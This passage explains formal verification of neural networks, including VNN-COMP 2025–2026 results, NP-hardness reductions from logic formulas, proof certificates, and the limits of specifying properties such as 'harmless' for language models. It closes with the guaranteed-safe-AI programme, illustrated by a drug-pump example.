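The C code must still compute the correct sums, which requires a separate proof because the allowances cover only rounding errors. Murray's certifier also handles only plain layers with ReLU, so it can't yet certify a transformer such as the one in llama2.c, which uses softmax and normalisation.

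## Which properties of the trained model can be proved, and why not the rest?

Network verifiers prove statements of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set." Examples are that no small change to a particular image changes its classification (robustness), or that a small controller never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Verifiers can now prove or disprove many such statements, in a few cases for networks with more than 100 million weights. Some statements take too long to check, and most of what people want from a language model can't yet be written in this form.

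### What verifiers can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, is the best measure of the current scale. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or supply a counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

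The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It encloses the network's output between straight lines, as described in the previous section, and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
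| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | Limits on the advice over ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's vector | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance when demand changes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
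| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Robustness when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly +1 and −1 weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness to pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all the VGG16 properties and left more than a third of the transformer properties unsettled. Part of the reason is that the time limit averaged 20 minutes for VGG16 and was 100 seconds for the transformers. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another and use softmax, and straight-line bounds fit these operations less tightly than they fit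 ReLU. The transformer problems had also been filtered to remove those that a simple method could already prove.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result is hard to judge. The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the proposers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

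Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 of the main-track problems and received no penalties. AI can therefore already write verifiers nearly as strong as the best that people have developed over several years.

### How a logical formula becomes a network

One obstacle to larger proofs is computing time. No known verifier is fast on every network, and the reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A few small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the work of logic:

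- **not a** is 1 − a.
- **a or b** is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise.
- **and**, for m values, is ReLU(their sum − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if all of them are 1.

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

The formula is true only when a and b are both true. But a network's inputs can also be fractions. If a and b are both 0.5, every "or" gadget above returns 1. These values would also satisfy a fourth clause, (not a or not b), even though adding it makes the formula impossible to satisfy with only true and false.

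A further gadget therefore has to reject fractions. The distance |a − 1/2| equals ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − a). For inputs between 0 and 1, it reaches 1/2 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows how to merge all the gadgets into one hidden layer with a single output. For this formula, the result is

y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a).

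The two distances add up to at most 1. Each of the other three terms belongs to one clause and subtracts 1 if a and b are whole numbers that make the clause false.

| a | b | False clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a or b | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a or not b | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | not a or b | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0 |

The property that y is below 1 for all a and b between 0 and 1 is false, and its only counterexample, a = b = 1, is the solution of the formula. Adding the fourth clause subtracts a further term, ReLU(a + b − 1), which lowers y to 0 at that point. The property is then true, and the formula has no solution. In both cases, a verifier that decides whether the property holds also decides whether the formula has a solution.

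The same recipe works for hundreds of variables, using two neurons for each variable and one for each clause. Deciding whether such formulas have a solution is NP-complete when clauses may have three terms, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. The recipe shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is at least as hard. That problem is NP-complete too, because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gave this result for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

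Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying the exact bit-level behaviour of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much harder problems. The result depends on a specification notation that can define extremely wide binary numbers in a few symbols. With ordinary 8-bit inputs and weights, you can still check a counterexample quickly by running the network, so the problem stays in NP.

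### Why many hard-looking problems are easy

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of true and false, but four tools settled all 100 problems in about 100 seconds or less each. Solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, for example when one clause forces the value of a variable.

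Tools for verifying trained networks have improved just as much. When researchers first published the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Ordinary networks can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems. The competition used a sample of 60 that deliberately included many slow cases, and the winner settled 38.

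Difficulty also depends on which neurons a network uses to compute its function. A verifier saves time on a ReLU whose input always has the same sign, because it needs to consider only one case. A program called Relusplitter removes this advantage by replacing such neurons with others that together compute the same function. The best two tools settled all 120 problems in a set that included such rewritten networks, but the tool that came third overall settled only 94.

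### Two weight files and one verified engine

The other obstacle is the lack of a specification, which faster solvers would not fix. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out that for images and text it is often impractical, and perhaps impossible, to specify what a network should do. This is largely why research has concentrated on robustness, which can be specified with only an example input and a distance. But robustness is a weak substitute for correctness, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

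For language models, no formula over tokens defines "truthful" or "harmless", because both depend on facts that the tokens don't contain. Whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the state of the bridge, and whether a chemistry answer does harm depends partly on who reads it.

A proof about the engine doesn't fill this gap because it covers every set of weights equally, as the earlier example with all-zero weights showed. Suppose file A contains a good model whose last layer has its own weights, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in its vocabulary. Someone copies the file and, in the last matrix, swaps the two rows that produce the logits for those tokens. The resulting file B has the same length and header as file A.

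When asked about a poisonous mushroom, the first model answers that it is unsafe to eat. The second model gives "safe" the logit that the first gave "unsafe", so it answers that the mushroom is safe. A fully verified engine runs both files exactly as specified, because both are well formed.

The model stories15M accepts texts of up to 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 10^1153 texts of full length. Even with a solver that could instantly check any formula against all of them, the user would still have to supply a formula that separates true answers from false ones.

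AI-written proofs have the same limit, because a proof checker can't determine whether a definition of "harmful" matches what people mean by the word. A language model could write a long and sensible definition, but people would still have to try it on examples and argue about the results.

In practice, people use a simpler condition as a stand-in. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) counted how often a small language model refused harmful requests. A script scored an answer as a correct refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and nothing from a list of harmful phrases. This condition is precise enough for a theorem, but an answer could satisfy it by apologising for the delay and then giving dangerous instructions in words that aren't on the list.

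### Properties defined by examples or by another network

A second network can also serve as the stand-in. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula describes what a vehicle 20 metres away looks like, so another network estimates the distance from the picture, and each property requires that estimate to be close to the requested distance. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12.

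Developers could do the same for a language model by using a classifier that scores text for harm. The theorem would be about the score, so all the classifier's mistakes would become part of the definition of harm. Because the theorem has to cover all prompts, it would also depend on how the classifier scores strange texts that it has never been run on.

The text classifiers in the table above have a similar gap. Their creators took sentences, such as ones in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and made variants of each by changing letters or words or by rephrasing it. A language model turned every variant into a vector of 30 numbers. The property requires the classifier to give the same class to every point in the smallest box that contains those vectors.

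A proof of this property covers infinitely many points, but the vector for a new wording may lie outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors. Counterexamples are hard to interpret, because they may be points that correspond to no sentence.

Some useful properties can be stated without defining a good answer. Alberti and colleagues give the example of two networks whose outputs must stay within 0.125 of each other for every input in a given range. A developer could use such a property to compare a quantised network with the original. However, if the original gives bad advice, a quantised network proved to agree closely with it probably does too.

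### A better language for properties

Most verifiers read properties written in a language called VNN-LIB. Its first version had no formal grammar or precise meaning, so different tools accepted slightly different files, and it allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a language whose grammar, types and meaning are defined exactly. Roy, Antony and colleagues also wrote these definitions in the proof assistant Agda to check their consistency.

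A property in the new version can refer to several networks, to values inside a network, or to two runs of the same network. For example, "a larger first input never lowers the output" compares two runs. In VNN-COMP 2026, a new set of 50 properties tested the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and several tools refuted all 50. The new version also declares the number type of each tensor, so a user can state whether a property concerns floating-point numbers. Every problem set in the competition's main track was available in the new version.

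The new version's conditions are still arithmetic and comparisons on tensor elements, so it makes precise properties easier to state but doesn't make "truthful" any more precise. It also takes the network's meaning from ONNX, including all the gaps described earlier.

Alberti and colleagues describe another gap, which matters for C programs. Code outside the network often rescales the inputs first. If a program divides pixel values from 0 to 255 by 255, a property that lets each input change by 0.1 covers changes of 25.5 brightness levels. If the C code leaves out the division, the same proof covers changes of only 0.1 brightness levels and applies to images that are almost completely black.

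### Checking a verifier's proof

As with software verifiers, anyone who relies on a "proved" verdict usually has to trust a large, complicated program. Even α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one answer in 2026. The verifier Marabou reduces the need for this trust by producing a certificate with each proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a program that checks these certificates and proves that the program never accepts one if a counterexample exists.

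Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f1 = ReLU(2 · x1 + x2)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 2 · f2 − f1

Suppose we want to prove that y never reaches 4. The last equation means that 2 · f2 − f1 − y is always 0. We know that f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, so if y were 4 or more, the expression would be at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, which contradicts the equation.

A certificate records how to reach such a contradiction by listing a multiplier for each equation, in this case 1 for the last equation and 0 for the others. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, inserts the limits and confirms that the total can't be 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution. Checking the multipliers takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding them can take a long time.

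ReLU isn't linear, so harder problems need separate cases for its negative and positive inputs. The certificate becomes a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker also has to confirm that no case is missing.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 certificates for networks with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons, and it accepted all of them. Checking took about 25 seconds on average, nearly five times as long as Marabou needed to find the proof, partly because the checker calculates with exact numbers. They left out certificates larger than 5 MB and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations. Users still have to trust the translation from the network file into equations. The result applies to exact arithmetic, so an engine that rounds needs the allowances from the previous section.

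No VNN-COMP tool has to supply such a certificate yet. Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal.

### Certificates for language models

BlockCert produces what it calls certificates for much larger models, including TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-3B. It copies the weights of each block into a simple Python program and runs that program on inputs recorded from the original model. The certificate contains the largest difference between the program's outputs and the original model's, several related measurements, and fingerprints of the files. For TinyLlama, the inputs came from four short prompts and then from ten more varied ones.

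Anyone can repeat these measurements, so the certificate is a well-documented test. Andric states clearly that it guarantees nothing about other prompts.

Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about how the differences add up. If block i differs from its copy by at most e_i on every input, and later blocks multiply distances by at most their Lipschitz constants L, then the final difference is at most

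the sum over all blocks i of e_i × (the product of L for every later block).

The theorem is correct, but its constants are too large for it to be useful here. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, Andric estimated values of L between about 160,000 and 600,000. If L were 200,000 for every block, the formula would allow an error in the first block to grow by a factor of about 10^111. The largest difference measured was about 2. The theorem also needs limits that hold for every input, but the measured ones come from a few prompts.

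*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, keeps the same most likely next token when the vectors that enter the network change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 cases. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2, because some certificates were false with a smaller factor. With a factor of 2, random tests and targeted searches found no false certificate among 450 cases from GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the factor was chosen by sampling.

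The property also has little to do with what users care about, because they choose whole tokens, each with its own fixed vector, and can almost never change a vector by as little as 0.002. Researchers are still working on larger changes and larger models. A 2026 paper from the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT describes ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models, so the sizes given here may soon be out of date.

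### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove statements about an AI system's effects instead of its text. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The programme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm per year.

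A drug pump shows how this could work. Suppose a neural network chooses an hourly dose d, and the world model is

concentration next hour = 0.8 × concentration now + d.

The specification requires the concentration to stay at or below 10. If the C program limits every dose to 2 before sending it to the pump, the proof takes one line. A concentration of at most 10 becomes at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 an hour later, so a concentration that starts at or below 10 never exceeds 10.

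This proof works for any weights, so the dose limit holds even if the network is badly trained or someone has swapped two rows of a matrix. The developers have to verify only the line that limits the dose and the memory safety of the program around it. The approach is attractive mainly because a small verified program can enforce a rule on a large network that nobody understands. The rule is also about a measurable quantity, which is much easier to specify than "harmless".

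The proof also assumes that 0.8 of the drug remains after an hour. In a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly, 0.9 might remain. The same doses could then push the concentration towards 20, twice the limit, even though the theorem and the code are both correct.

Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that people don't have complete enough models of human bodies, minds or societies, or enough data about their current state, to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. On this view, guarantees of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues want will remain limited to simple, well-understood systems.

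Using a cautious world model resolves part of the objection. If the pump's designers assume that up to 0.95 of the drug may remain, a dose limit of 0.5 keeps the concentration at or below 10 for every patient covered by that assumption. But that is a quarter of the earlier dose and may be too little to treat most patients. Even a claim that at most one patient in 1,000 exceeds the concentration limit depends on medical data about how quickly patients clear the drug. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what millions of readers do with the chatbot's answers, and no such model exists.

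Dickson also doubted that AI would soon make such proofs much easier to produce. Since then, AI systems have proved properties of the compiled code of more than 100 libraries and of Signal's messaging library, so the objection that proofs take too much labour is now much weaker. The objection about world models is as strong as before. Those proofs rely on the behaviour of processors, which manufacturers define in detail, and nobody has defined the behaviour of patients or readers in comparable detail.

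Work on the approach continues on a small scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds it through its Safeguarded AI programme, which also supported some of the work on the Imandra checker. VNN-COMP 2026 included several problems that combine a network with a model of its surroundings. In one set of 12, the properties must hold for every state within the limits of a control task, not just near a few examples. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

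Another set concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone with four rotors. To make verification easier, the set replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The proofs apply only to a drone that moves as the network predicts, and extending them to a real drone would require a limit on how far its motion can differ from those predictions.
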